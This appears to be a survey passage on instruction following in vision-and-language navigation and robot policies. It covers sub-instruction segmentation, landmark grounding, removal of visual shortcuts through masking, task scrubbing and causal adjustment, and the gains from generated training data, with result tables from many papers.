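*Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Hong, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Fine-Grained R2R dataset. Grammatical rules split each instruction into an average of 3.6 sub-instructions, and crowd workers matched these to parts of the path. The agent reads one sub-instruction at a time. A shifting module estimates whether the next action will complete it, and training adds a loss for that decision to the usual action loss. The table shows results in unseen R2R buildings.

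| Agent | Success, whole instruction | Success, one segment at a time | nDTW, whole | nDTW, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original R2R agent | 21.8% | 22.9% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Speaker-Follower | 29.8% | 34.7% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Self-Monitoring | 40.7% | 42.4% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Back-Translation | 46.6% | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The strongest agent gained nothing. Even the best shifting module detected only 21% of the steps at which it should have moved to the next segment. Some of the gains may therefore come from reading less text at once rather than from following the segments accurately.

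*BabyWalk* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) does not need human segment labels. Rules split the text into segments, a classifier checks the views along the path for landmarks, and an algorithm divides the path to best match the landmarks in each segment. The agent first learns the segments by imitation. In reinforcement learning, it practises only the last segment of the route, then the last two, and so on up to four.

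| Training | Success, unseen R4R | CLS | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of segments | 24.7% | 27.9% | 11.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning on whole instructions | 25.0% | 45.5% | 13.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning on one to four segments | 27.3% | 49.4% | 17.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised CLS, as expected, since CLS was the reward. Gradually increasing the length added about 4 points to both CLS and SDTW.

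Landmark-RxR has human labels for longer routes. It divides the English instructions of the RxR dataset into sub-instructions. *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) introduced RxR, in which 44.5% of the routes are not the shortest way to the goal. Keji He and colleagues compared several mixtures of training data by testing agents in unseen buildings.

| Training data | Success | Segments failed |
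|---|---|---|
| Segments only | 18.6% | 40.2% |
| Whole instructions only | 20.7% | 38.1% |
| Both | 26.2% | 34.5% |
| Both, plus runs of consecutive segments | 28.4% | 32.0% |

For the last column, whenever the agent failed to reach the next landmark, the researchers moved it there and then gave it the rest of the instruction. This kept an early mistake from affecting the scores for later segments.

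Segments alone did worse than whole instructions, so they seem to work best as an addition. They also helped on R2R, where adding them to the training data raised success in unseen buildings to 40.1%, while adding whole RxR instructions left it at about 33%. The gain may come from better alignment, or from length, since segments average 21 words, much closer to R2R's 29 than to the 101 of a whole English RxR instruction.

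Landmarks can also serve as intermediate goals. He and colleagues tried a reward that samples two landmarks from each route and gives +1 for each one the agent comes close to and −1 for each one it misses. The success rate was 34.9%, compared with 32.7% for a reward based only on the final goal. A second version gave landmarks ten times the usual weight in nDTW. It reached 33.7%, but standard nDTW combined with a goal reward reached 33.6%, so the extra weight made almost no difference.

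### Matching words to views

RxR's annotators described their routes aloud while moving through the building, which let Ku and colleagues align each word with the direction of the camera. They used these traces to train the agent's visual attention, the weights that it gives to different parts of its view. The added loss is

−log(share of attention on the parts the annotator saw)

If that share is 60%, the loss is 0.51. Training with this loss had little effect in unseen buildings. The success rate went from 22.2% to 21.9% in English, 23.0% to 22.6% in Hindi and 23.1% to 23.2% in Telugu, and nDTW rose by at most 0.9 points. A similar loss for attention to words did not help.

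The traces may be too coarse. After the first viewpoint, annotators typically saw 27% of the panorama, an area that can contain many objects. The word labels include everything the annotator had said so far, so they do not single out the phrase that applies to the current step.

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Entity-Landmark Adaptive Pre-training for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, used more precise labels. Annotators marked phrases such as "the white dining table" in R2R instructions and drew boxes around the matching objects or places. The method, GELA, continues the pretraining of an existing agent with three losses:

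- Phrase: given a landmark's part of the view, find the words that refer to it.
- Box: given the words, predict the landmark's box.
- Contrast: make the representations of matching words and views more similar than those of unrelated ones.

| Added losses | Success, unseen buildings | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Phrase | 65.8% | 60.7% |
| Box | 65.6% | 60.1% |
| Contrast | 66.3% | 61.7% |
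| Phrase and box | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| All three | 69.2% | 63.4% |

The versions trained with only one loss also had extra pretraining but gained at most 0.6 points, so more training alone probably does not explain the 3.5-point gain from using all three losses. It is unclear why the losses work so much better together. *DELAN*, a 2024 navigation method, also contrasts landmark words with views, using other examples in the batch as negatives.

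GELA also increased the attention between phrases and their landmarks, but this does not show that the agent's actions depend on the landmarks. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, tested that dependence in eight recent navigation models on 7,228 examples. They replaced the named landmark with a patch of average colour, then did the same to a region of equal size and shape elsewhere. If D_T and D_R are the resulting changes in the model's output, the landmark's specific effect is

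E = D_T − D_R

The researchers tested 23 combinations of model, output type and edited frames. All 23 reacted to blanking the whole image, but only six reacted reliably more to the landmark than to the other region. A low E does not prove that a model ignores the landmark, because the landmark's outline and surroundings remain visible.

E was almost unrelated to how strongly attention and gradients pointed to the landmark, with a median correlation of 0.047. Measuring E before and after training is therefore a better way to check whether word-level training has worked than inspecting attention maps.

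### Subtask labels for robot policies

Robot demonstrations usually have one instruction for the whole episode, such as "put the fruit in the bowl". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) finds that current VLAs are weak at following instructions about how to do a task, as distinct from what task to do. It suggests that these episode-level labels are the cause. Subtask labels describe each stage of the task, much as CAST's atomic commands describe each turn of a route.

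Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, come closest to a matched comparison. They label the same demonstrations at three levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Open the cabinet, put the apple and banana in the bowl, close the cabinet |
| Subtask | Put the apple in the bowl |
| Primitive | Grasp the apple |

For RoboCasa 365, the primitives are found by detecting when the gripper opens or closes and how the arm moves. Each segment is also described in four styles, from a terse command to a detailed account of the movement. All the policies start from the same weights and train for 120,000 steps. The policy trained on all the levels and styles did best on both RoboCasa 365 and BEHAVIOR-1K, another household benchmark.

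However, the instructions given during the test also differed between conditions, so the training labels may not account for the whole gain. A script or a larger model broke the task into steps for the policy, so the experiment tests whether a policy carries out the current subtask, but not whether it can work out by itself which step of a long instruction it has reached.

Other results are harder to attribute to any one component. *InstructVLA* (2025) trains a robot policy to reason about its task and break it into subtasks. The policy outperformed a fine-tuned OpenVLA by 96% on 80 new tasks, but the two differ in architecture as well as training data. *PDRVLA* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines subtask labels with written reasoning and predictions of how the scene will change. Its 99.3% success rate on LIBERO reflects the whole system, and vision-only policies can largely pass that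 benchmark.

The evidence for supervising object locations is stronger because Ji and colleagues got large gains from LDS, their loss for marking the requested object.

### The cost of labels and the errors in them

Labeling segments by hand takes a lot of annotator time. In He and colleagues' study, 30 annotators spent about 2,700 hours on 166,740 segments, or nearly five minutes per instruction. RxR's annotators took 458 seconds per instruction, but that includes exploring the route, describing it and transcribing the recording. The alignment took almost no extra work, which makes spoken instructions attractive for a new dataset.

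Automatic labelling is far easier to scale. Wang and colleagues labelled 1.88 million robot episodes, reusing existing subtask labels where they could and having a vision-language model segment the rest. The model usually receives one frame per second, and its labels are also applied to the frames in between. Even if the model describes every sampled frame correctly, a boundary can be up to a second off, or 30 frames in a 30 Hz recording.

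Small errors matter because the segments are short. In the example at the start of this section, placing the second boundary one step late would pair "leave the room" with the first step towards the stairs. Landmark-RxR's segments average 1.6 steps, so an error of one step can pair most of a segment with the wrong words.

BabyWalk's agent transferred better from R2R to the longer R4R routes than from R4R to R2R. Zhu and colleagues suggest that noisy segmentation of R4R may be the cause, since their algorithm has no information about where two R2R routes were joined.

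Checking the text and the path separately helps locate such errors. Hong and colleagues compared their automatic text divisions with 300 made by hand, and had people mark the path boundaries. For LIBERO, *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) uses a language model to propose subtasks, then refines the labels according to their uncertainty. Keeping whole instructions in the training data also limits the damage, because a misplaced boundary does not affect them.

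### Following order instead of content

An agent can learn what usually happens in the second segment without reading it. If every demonstration moves the apple first and the banana second, the policy can ignore both names. Hong and colleagues' shifting module receives the number of remaining segments as an input, which helps it predict when to move on but could also let it rely on counting.

The direct test is to reorder the instruction's segments in a scene where both orders are possible. Shuffling an ordinary route description is less informative because the new route may not exist, in which case any agent would fail.

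| Change | An agent that uses the words | An agent that uses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the banana first, then the apple | Moves the banana first | Moves the apple first |
| Start at the carpet and omit the first segment | Goes through the door | Repeats the usual first movement |
| Add "look at the painting" before the second segment | Looks, then goes through the door | Goes through the door without looking |

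Evaluations should score the first object or landmark the agent reaches, because the agent may complete both subtasks in the wrong order and still end in the right state. If it reaches the wrong one first, the training data needs demonstrations of the same subtasks in different orders.

### Losing constraints from the rest of the instruction

Some words apply to more than one segment. "Don't use the stairs" at the start of an instruction may matter only at the end, and by then an agent that reads one segment at a time no longer sees it. The meaning of "stop" also depends on context. R4R joins two R2R routes, so many of its instructions contain a "stop" or "wait" in the middle.

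Hong and colleagues found that reading one segment at a time lowered the Back-Translation agent's success on R4R from 31.2% to 21.5%. They attribute the drop to the misplaced stops and the lack of instructions for the steps that join the two routes. The agent's nDTW rose from 0.39 to 0.48, which they interpret as better instruction-following. But its average path shrank from 39.7 metres to 7.8, less than half the length of a typical described route, so the higher score may just reflect less wandering.

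BabyWalk gives its agent a summary of earlier segments and what it did in them. Without this memory, success on R4R fell from 27.3% to 18.9%. This shows that context matters, but not that the memory preserves constraints. In the best version, the weight of an earlier segment falls by about 39% with each new segment. By the eighth segment, the first has only 2% of the total weight. This weighting suits directions the agent has already carried out, but not a prohibition that still applies.

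A test for this failure needs a scene with two ways to finish, such as stairs and a lift, and three versions of the instruction:

1. Leave out the constraint and record which way the agent usually goes.
2. Forbid that way in the first segment.
3. Move the same prohibition to the last segment.

An agent that obeys only the third version can follow the prohibition but loses it between segments. Repeating the prohibition in every segment it applies to should help, and so should keeping the whole instruction visible beside the current segment. If the agent disobeys the third version too, better memory will not be enough, and it needs demonstrations in which the prohibition changes the route.

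## Suppressing misleading visual cues and confounders

Suppose a robot learns to put a cube on the left or right mat. In the demonstrations, the background is brown whenever the instruction is "left" and white whenever it is "right". The policy can then choose a mat by looking at the background instead of following the instruction. Most of the remedies described so far add data or strengthen the policy's use of language. Engineers can also weaken the cue, in three ways.

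| Approach | In this example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Mask out the background | Someone knows which part of the input carries the cue, and no task needs that part |
| Make the cue unreliable | Keep changing how the policy represents the background during training | The instruction stays reliable, and the policy keeps the visual details it needs to move |
| Adjust for the cue statistically | Average the predictions over both backgrounds | Someone has identified and measured the cue, and each task appears with each background |

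All three require someone to judge what should not matter, because the demonstrations fit "follow the instruction" and "follow the background" equally well. That judgement depends on the task, since a cup's colour can be a distraction in one instruction and essential to another.

### Why extra information can hurt

Removing an irrelevant input can help a network, even though the network could in principle learn to ignore it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the recorded actions well. On the road, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to base its braking on the pedestrian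 instead.

In a driving simulator, too, giving a policy the car's recent positions improved its predictions on held-out demonstrations, but its average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

De Haan and colleagues look for the inputs that matter in three steps:

1. Encode each observation as a list of separate factors.
2. Train one policy with a different random subset of the factors hidden each time, and tell it which ones are hidden.
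3. Run the policy with various subsets hidden, and keep the subset that earns the most reward or agrees best with an expert.

The tests used three Atari games, with the player's previous action printed on the screen as a deliberate distraction. In two games, the policy trained with the search performed as well as one that never saw the distraction. Hiding random factors during training, without the search, helped in only one game. The method also needs the factors to be separate, and on a simple control task it did worse when each input mixed relevant and irrelevant information.

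Step 3 is necessary because it's generally impossible to tell from recorded demonstrations which inputs caused the expert's actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids the search by targeting one known nuisance, the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) varies the starting state instead, but tests this only on two simple control systems. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each kind of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix unless an expert could answer questions during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one kind works on another.

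### Masking features consistently

In navigation, the best-known masking method is environmental dropout, from Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*. Their agent sees 36 views at each viewpoint, each encoded as a vector f of 2,048 image features. Dropout multiplies it, element by element, by a random mask ξ:

f′ = f ⊙ ξ

Each element of ξ is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise, which keeps the average unchanged.

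Ordinary feature dropout draws a new mask for every view, so a chair removed from one view can still appear in the next. With a dropout probability of 0.5, the chance that a given feature disappears from all 36 views is about 1 in 69 billion. Environmental dropout applies one mask to the whole building, which is like removing every chair from it. A speaker model then generates instructions for routes through the altered building, and the agent trains on them with the same mask.

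| Training | Success, seen buildings | Success, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Human instructions only | 55.3% | 46.5% |
| With generated instructions | 58.1% | 48.2% |
| With feature dropout | 58.4% | 48.4% |
| With environmental dropout, different masks for speaker and agent | 57.3% | 49.0% |
| With environmental dropout, same mask | 62.1% | 52.2% |

Feature dropout added almost nothing, so consistency made the difference. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the photographs with maps of object types, so that a mask actually removed a type of object. The success rate was 50.5% without dropout, 50.2% with feature dropout and 52.0% with environmental dropout.

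The correct route stays the same, as it does in the altered environments that Wang and colleagues use in their cycles, so the method can't teach the agent to choose between instructions.

### Mixing two environments

A more elaborate version, from Parvaneh, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation*, blends the features z of one route with the features z′ of another:

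z̃ = u ⊙ z + (1 − u) ⊙ z′

where each element of u lies between 0 and 1. The method searches for a u close to 1, meaning a small change, that makes the agent choose a different action, while a speaker model still finds the original instruction plausible for the altered route. Training then teaches the agent to take the original actions anyway. These are not counterfactual examples in the sense used so far, because the correct action doesn't change.

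The table shows success in unseen buildings.

| Training | No mixing | Random u | Searched u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 42.6% | 45.5% | 46.4% |
| With reinforcement learning | 44.9% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| With generated instructions too | 50.3% | 52.4% | 53.5% |

Random mixing produced most of the gain. The search added about 1 point, which is roughly the sampling error of a single success rate on the 2,349 test instructions, although it helped in all three comparisons. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, raised similar doubts in their published reviews. One noted the lack of significance tests. Another was not convinced that the method worked for the stated reasons and wanted evidence that the blended features changed the agent's decisions.

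### Task scrubbing

Random masks treat every feature alike. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, instead target whatever visual information gives the task away. Their method, task scrubbing, trains a classifier and the policy against each other:

1. Average the visual tokens from all the cameras. These are the vectors that the vision encoder passes to the rest of the policy.
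2. Have a small classifier predict from this average which task the demonstration shows.
3. Train the classifier to predict correctly.
4. Reverse the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the vision encoder, so that the encoder changes in the direction that makes the classifier wrong.
5. Train the policy on the demonstrated actions at the same time.

The total loss is

L = L_action + w L_task

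where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. Because of the reversal, the vision encoder follows the gradient of L_action − w L_task instead. It tries to help the policy act while hindering the classifier.

If the classifier recognises the brown background from one set of features, the encoder alters them. The classifier then finds another set, and the encoder alters those too. The policy receives the same shifting features, whereas the instruction always identifies the task the same way, so using the instruction becomes the easier way to lower the action loss.

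Gerigk and colleagues tested this with a viewpoint experiment like the one Xing and colleagues devised. Two LIBERO-Spatial tasks each have their own camera angles in training, and the crossed test swaps those angles. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed episodes in which the gripper first closes nearer to the wrong bowl position. The figures compare results before and after adding task scrubbing, each averaged over three training runs.

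| Policy | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | In-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1, with an older vision-language model | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |

The result is clearest for π0, which lost the shortcut with almost no drop in ordinary performance. The average for π0.5 combines two runs in which scrubbing worked with a third in which the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%.

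SmolVLA had no shortcut to remove, yet its crossed success rose by 63 points and its ordinary success by 12, so scrubbing must have helped it in some other way. SmolVLA normally keeps its vision encoder frozen, so the researchers gave it a small trainable adapter for the reversed gradient to act on. They don't report results for the adapter without the classifier, so the extra trainable layers could explain part of the gain.

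The method also worked on other cues. In the RoboTwin simulator, with the brown and white backgrounds, π0's crossed success rose from 0% to 62%, and its shortcut rate fell from 100% to 0%. π0.5 again did less well. It still had a shortcut rate of 39%, and its in-distribution success fell from 97% to 57%. On a real two-armed robot, a towel in the background and the colour of a cup both revealed the task. Scrubbing raised SmolVLA-V1's crossed success from 0% to 100% in 40 trials, with one training run per condition.

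### The cue is still there after scrubbing

During training, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, but the visual tokens still contained information that identified the task. When Gerigk and colleagues trained new linear probes on the finished policies, the probes could consistently identify the task. The encoder had only made the information hard to use during training.

What changed was the policy's reliance on it. The researchers measured this as the language share,

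S_L / (S_L + S_V)

where S_L is how far the policy's internal representation of the action moves when only the instruction changes, and S_V how far it moves when only the visual cue changes. Both count only movement along the line between the two tasks. If the instruction moves it three times as far as the cue does, the share is 75%. Scrubbing raised the share sharply.

A classifier's failure during training therefore does not prove that the cue is gone. Because the cue remains available, later fine-tuning without the classifier might bring the shortcut back. Gerigk and colleagues did not test this, so the crossed test would be worth repeating after any further training.

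Training data alone do not determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. π0 and SmolVLA were trained on the same demonstrations, but π0 took the shortcut in 99% of crossed episodes and SmolVLA in none. In both policies, visual information pushed the action towards the cue in the early layers, but SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to correct the action.

### What the tests leave open

Every experiment had two tasks. With more tasks, the policy will often need the visual details that identify a task. If only one scene contains a stove, for example, the stove identifies the task, and an encoder trained to hide the task might also hide the stove.

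Choosing w is a bigger practical problem. The best values ranged from 0.175 to 12, depending on the policy and the simulator. Gerigk and colleagues chose them using crossed success and shortcut rates from one training run, so their simulator scores are probably higher than someone without crossed tests could expect. They say that choosing w from in-distribution data alone remains unsolved. This objection applies less to the real-robot results, because those policies reused the weights chosen in LIBERO.

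### Penalising attention to images

To make policies depend more on language, Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image by including in the loss the average attention from the action tokens to the image tokens. The language share rose above 90% in every policy they tested.

| Policy | Crossed success, scrubbing | Crossed success, attention penalty | Shortcut rate, attention penalty |
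|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 73% | 67% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 64% | 56% | 0% |
| π0 | 48% | 3% | 68% |
| π0.5 | 28% | 0% | 79% |

The penalty did nearly as well as scrubbing for the SmolVLA policies but failed for the other two. Even a little attention can carry a decisive cue, and visual information can also reach the action through other tokens. The language share can also be misleading, since a policy can score over 90% on it and still follow the camera angle most of the time.

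### Listing the irrelevant changes in advance

Task scrubbing needs task labels. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) instead specifies which visual changes should make no difference. Its method, DILL, alters recorded videos by changing the viewpoint, surroundings, camera or image quality. A contrastive loss trains one encoder to give the same output for a clip and its altered version, while a second encoder learns to recognise the alteration. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few frames, and another loss discourages it from representing what the second encoder detects.

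On a crossed viewpoint test like the one above, DILL raised success from 0% to 58% and cut the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05. It averaged 69.1% on images with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds or noise, while a policy with the same architecture trained on the same altered data reached 38.2%, so the altered data alone don't explain the gain. On unaltered images, the two were about equal, with DILL at 81.6% and the other policy at 82.0%.

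### Back-door adjustment

The third approach treats the cue as the result of confounding. A confounder is something that influences both an input and the outcome, and so creates a correlation between them. For a navigation agent, a simple causal graph has two branches:

environment → visual features → action

environment → instruction → action

The building determines what the agent sees and influences which routes people describe there. The visual features affect the action directly, because the agent has to see where the door is. They are also linked to the action through a back-door path, which runs from the features back to the building and then through the instruction to the action.

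Let f be a feature, e the environment and a the action. The ordinary prediction from the feature is

P(a | f) = Σ_e P(a | f, e) P(e | f)

Back-door adjustment replaces the last factor:

P(a | do(f)) = Σ_e P(a | f, e) P(e)

The notation do(f) means that someone sets the feature by hand, which breaks its link with the environment. The formula gives the result of such an experiment, provided that e includes all the confounders.

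Suppose that half the junctions in a dataset are in homes and half are in offices, and that tables have no effect on which way the routes turn.

| | Homes | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions with a table in view | 80% | 20% |
| Routes that turn left | 70% | 30% |

When a table is in view, the junction is in a home 80% of the time, so the ordinary prediction for a left turn is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. The adjusted prediction is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, the same as without a table, which is correct because the table is irrelevant.

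However, the agent can learn which way to go only from the instruction, not from the 50% figure. In this graph, an agent that uses the instruction does not need the adjustment, because knowing the instruction already blocks the back-door path. The adjustment can remove a bias towards turning left at tables without making the agent follow its instructions.

The adjustment also needs overlap. If every home had a table in view and no office did, there would be no data to estimate P(a | table, office). The same is true of the robot whose background is always brown for "left", so the adjustment is unavailable when the shortcut is strongest.

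### Front-door adjustment

If nobody has measured the confounder, front-door adjustment may still work. It uses a mediator m, something through which the feature has its whole effect on the action. The hidden confounder must not influence m except through the feature. The formula is

P(a | do(f)) = Σ_m P(m | f) Σ_f′ P(a | m, f′) P(f′)

where f′ runs over all the values the feature can take.

For example, a sofa may make people stop, but only if they notice it. The unrecorded style of the house affects both whether there is a sofa and how often routes end there. Half of the viewpoints have a sofa. People notice one 90% of the time when it is there and think they see one 10% of the time when it isn't. The table shows how often they stop.

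| | Sofa in view | No sofa in view |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a sofa | 80% | 60% |
| Notices none | 40% | 20% |

People stop at 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of viewpoints with a sofa. Averaging each row over the two kinds of viewpoint gives 70% for noticing a sofa and 30% for noticing none, so the adjusted figure is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. The adjustment removes the 10 points that come from the style of the house.

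### GOAT

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning*, built both back-door and front-door adjustments into a navigation agent called GOAT. The back-door module handles two kinds of confounder that they treat as observable: 50 room types, which a vision-language model identifies in the images, and 74 direction and landmark words in the instructions. The front-door module handles patterns that are harder to name, such as decoration, sentence structure and the usual shape of routes. It represents these patterns with clusters of features from the training data.

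| Version | Success, unseen buildings | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 75.3% | 64.7% |
| Back-door module | 76.4% | 67.1% |
| Front-door module | 76.5% | 66.9% |
| Both | 77.8% | 68.1% |

GOAT succeeded in 74.6% of episodes on R2R's final test, compared with 73% for the best earlier agents in the comparison. Performance clearly improved with the modules, but it is much less clear that they work by removing confounding.

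GOAT's back-door module assumes that an input x and a confounder z have separate effects that simply add up. The average over z is then

f_x(x) + E_z[f_z(z)]

where f_x and f_z are small network layers. GOAT can calculate the second term in two ways. One weights each confounder by its frequency in the training set, as the formula requires. The term is then the same for every input, so it acts like the constant that an ordinary network layer can add anyway. The other uses attention, which gives more weight to the confounders that resemble the current input. That brings back the dependence on the input that the adjustment is meant to remove.

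| Words | Rooms | Success, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Frequency | 75.2% |
| Frequency | Attention | 76.6% |
| Attention | Frequency | 77.8% |
| Attention | Attention | 76.0% |

The version closest to the formula, in the first row, did no better than the agent with neither module. The best version departs from the formula by using attention for the words.

The front-door module has a similar problem. Its mediator is the set of features that GOAT's own network selects, but the recorded actions came from the dataset's routes and did not depend on those features. The module also replaces the average over all inputs with attention to the stored clusters that best match the current input. This gives the agent a memory of typical training features, which may well be useful but does not estimate a causal effect.

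Later systems use the same approach. *CLASH* (2025) puts both kinds of module into an agent that moves continuously instead of jumping between viewpoints. *CausalVAD* (2026) applies back-door adjustment to driving and, because the confounder is hidden, learns a stand-in for it. The adjustment formula does not guarantee that a learned stand-in corresponds to the real confounder.

### Subtracting what the policy would do without words

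For robot arms, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, estimate the influence of the scene by running the policy with its instruction masked. The policy generates movements step by step. Let v_c be the step it predicts with the instruction and v_u the step without it. CofactVLA finds the part of v_c that is at right angles to v_u, which it calls v_⊥, and amplifies it:

v = v_c + γ v_⊥

with γ greater than 1. If v_u = (1, 0) and v_c = (0.8, 0.6), then v_⊥ = (0, 0.6). With γ = 1.5, the new step is (0.8, 1.5), which turns the movement from 37° to 62° away from the scene's usual direction. A second component removes directions in the policy's internal features that vary more without the instruction than with it.

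The amplification works only if the policy already responds somewhat to the instruction. If the policy ignores the instruction completely, v_c equals v_u, v_⊥ is zero and the amplification has no effect. The method's "confounder" also differs from the one in the graph above. In Zhang and colleagues' graph, it is a mediator because it lies on the path from the image to the action, and that path also carries information the robot needs to reach the object.

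CofactVLA scored 98.5% on standard LIBERO, compared with 96.9% for π0.5, the model it is built on. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies things like the camera, lighting and wording, it scored 69.1%, against 67.9% for the best version of OpenVLA-OFT. That comparison does not include π0.5, so it doesn't show how much the method itself contributed. Zhang and colleagues also report a gain of 52.3 percentage points on a real robot under unfamiliar conditions.

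### Are these the real confounders?

Wang and colleagues support their list of confounders with a calculation on R2R. When the word "table" appears, adjusting for the other keywords makes the probabilities of going forward, left and right more even, and they take this as a sign that those keywords are confounders. But adjusting for almost any variable related to both the word and the action will change the probabilities, whether or not it is a confounder. The keywords are also an odd choice for an agent that should follow instructions, because they include "right" and "kitchen", and averaging over these could remove information the agent needs to know where to go.

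It would be better to start by measuring what a trained agent depends on. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) replaces one input token at a time with an average one and measures how much the policy's output changes. If replacing the tokens that identify the room barely affects a navigation agent's choice, the room type is probably not its main shortcut. A large effect is harder to interpret, because the agent may have a good reason to use those tokens.

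GOAT's gains might also come from added capacity. The complete agent needs less computation than its rivals, so size alone doesn't explain its lead over them. But the version without the modules also lacks their layers and stored features, and Wang and colleagues' tables include no control of equal size. Such a control could keep every layer but fill the lists of confounders with random vectors, or with features from randomly chosen images. If it also reached about 77.8%, the gain would come from the extra layers and not from the choice of confounders. A crossed test of both versions would show whether either follows a new instruction in a familiar building, which GOAT's published tests don't measure.

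## Choosing between more data and targeted remedies

Most of the remedies so far are designed to get more out of a limited set of recordings. The same budget could instead pay for more buildings, more instructions or a better starting network. Researchers have been adding data longest in navigation, because a simulator can easily generate new routes and a speaker model can describe them.

### More routes through the same buildings

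Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained a speaker model on R2R's human instructions and used it to write instructions for 178,000 new routes through the training buildings. They trained an agent on the enlarged set, then fine-tuned it on the human instructions alone. The agent's success rate in unseen buildings rose from 19.9% to 24.6%. With only a quarter of the new routes, it reached 22.8%. Their complete system reached 53.5% on the final test, but most of the gain came from panoramic views and from using the speaker to choose among candidate routes.

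The new routes added variety to the training data. R2R's 61 training buildings have roughly 7,300 viewpoints, about 120 per building. The human instructions cover about 4,700 training routes, fewer than one per viewpoint, while the generated set has about 24 per viewpoint. An agent at a familiar viewpoint therefore needs the instruction to know where to go, as long as the speaker described the route correctly.

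*Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampler* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests whether training on harder routes helps more than training on random ones. A sampler proposes a route, a speaker model describes it, and the agent trains on the route and its description. The sampler's reward is the agent's loss, so it learns to propose routes that the agent handles badly. The table compares the agent's success in unseen buildings after training on equal numbers of random and hard routes.

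| Agent | No generated routes | Random routes | Hard routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original R2R agent | 22.1% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| Speaker-Follower | 29.9% | 36.1% | 38.8% |
| RCM | 35.0% | 45.6% | 47.7% |

For the two stronger agents, most of the gain came from adding generated routes, whether random or hard. Random routes stopped helping the original agent after about 60% of the generated data, while hard ones continued to help. On the final test, the advantage of hard routes shrank to between 0.6 and 1.5 points. A wrong description also produces a high loss, so the sampler may favour routes that the speaker describes badly.

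### New appearances and new buildings

*EnvEdit* (2022) keeps the human instructions and changes how the buildings look, for example by repainting the photographs in another style. This raised one agent's success rate in unseen buildings from 55.1% to 58.2%. All the views from one viewpoint had to share a style, but using one style for the whole building gave only 55.8%. Tan and colleagues' feature masks, in contrast, worked best when they covered a whole building. Like those masks, the edits leave the correct routes unchanged, so they can't teach an agent to choose between instructions.

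*A New Path* (Kamath, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) added both buildings and better instructions. The instructions came from Marky, a generator trained on RxR. People following Marky's instructions on RxR routes reached the goal 62% of the time, compared with 78% for human instructions. The table shows success in unseen buildings before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | RxR | R2R |
|---|---|---|
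| Human instructions only | 23.2% | 33.5% |
| With the older speaker's instructions | 25.0% | 41.0% |
| With Marky's instructions | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| With both | 45.0% | 40.3% |
| With both, and Marky's instructions for 491 more buildings | 55.6% | 52.5% |

Marky's advantage over the older speaker comes partly from quantity, since Marky supplied a million instructions for the original buildings and the speaker only 178,000. The fourth row is better evidence that quality matters, because adding the weaker instructions to the better ones lowered success by 5 points on RxR and 10 on R2R.

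A year later, *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) introduced ScaleVLN, with 4.9 million generated pairs from 1,291 buildings. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the numbers of buildings and paths separately.

| New buildings | New paths | Success, unseen buildings | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.9% | 62.8% |
| 200 | 0.7 million | 74.8% | 64.6% |
| 400 | 0.7 million | 75.2% | 65.3% |
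| 800 | 0.7 million | 76.3% | 66.0% |
| 800 | 1.4 million | 76.0% | 66.6% |
| 800 | 2.9 million | 76.6% | 67.7% |

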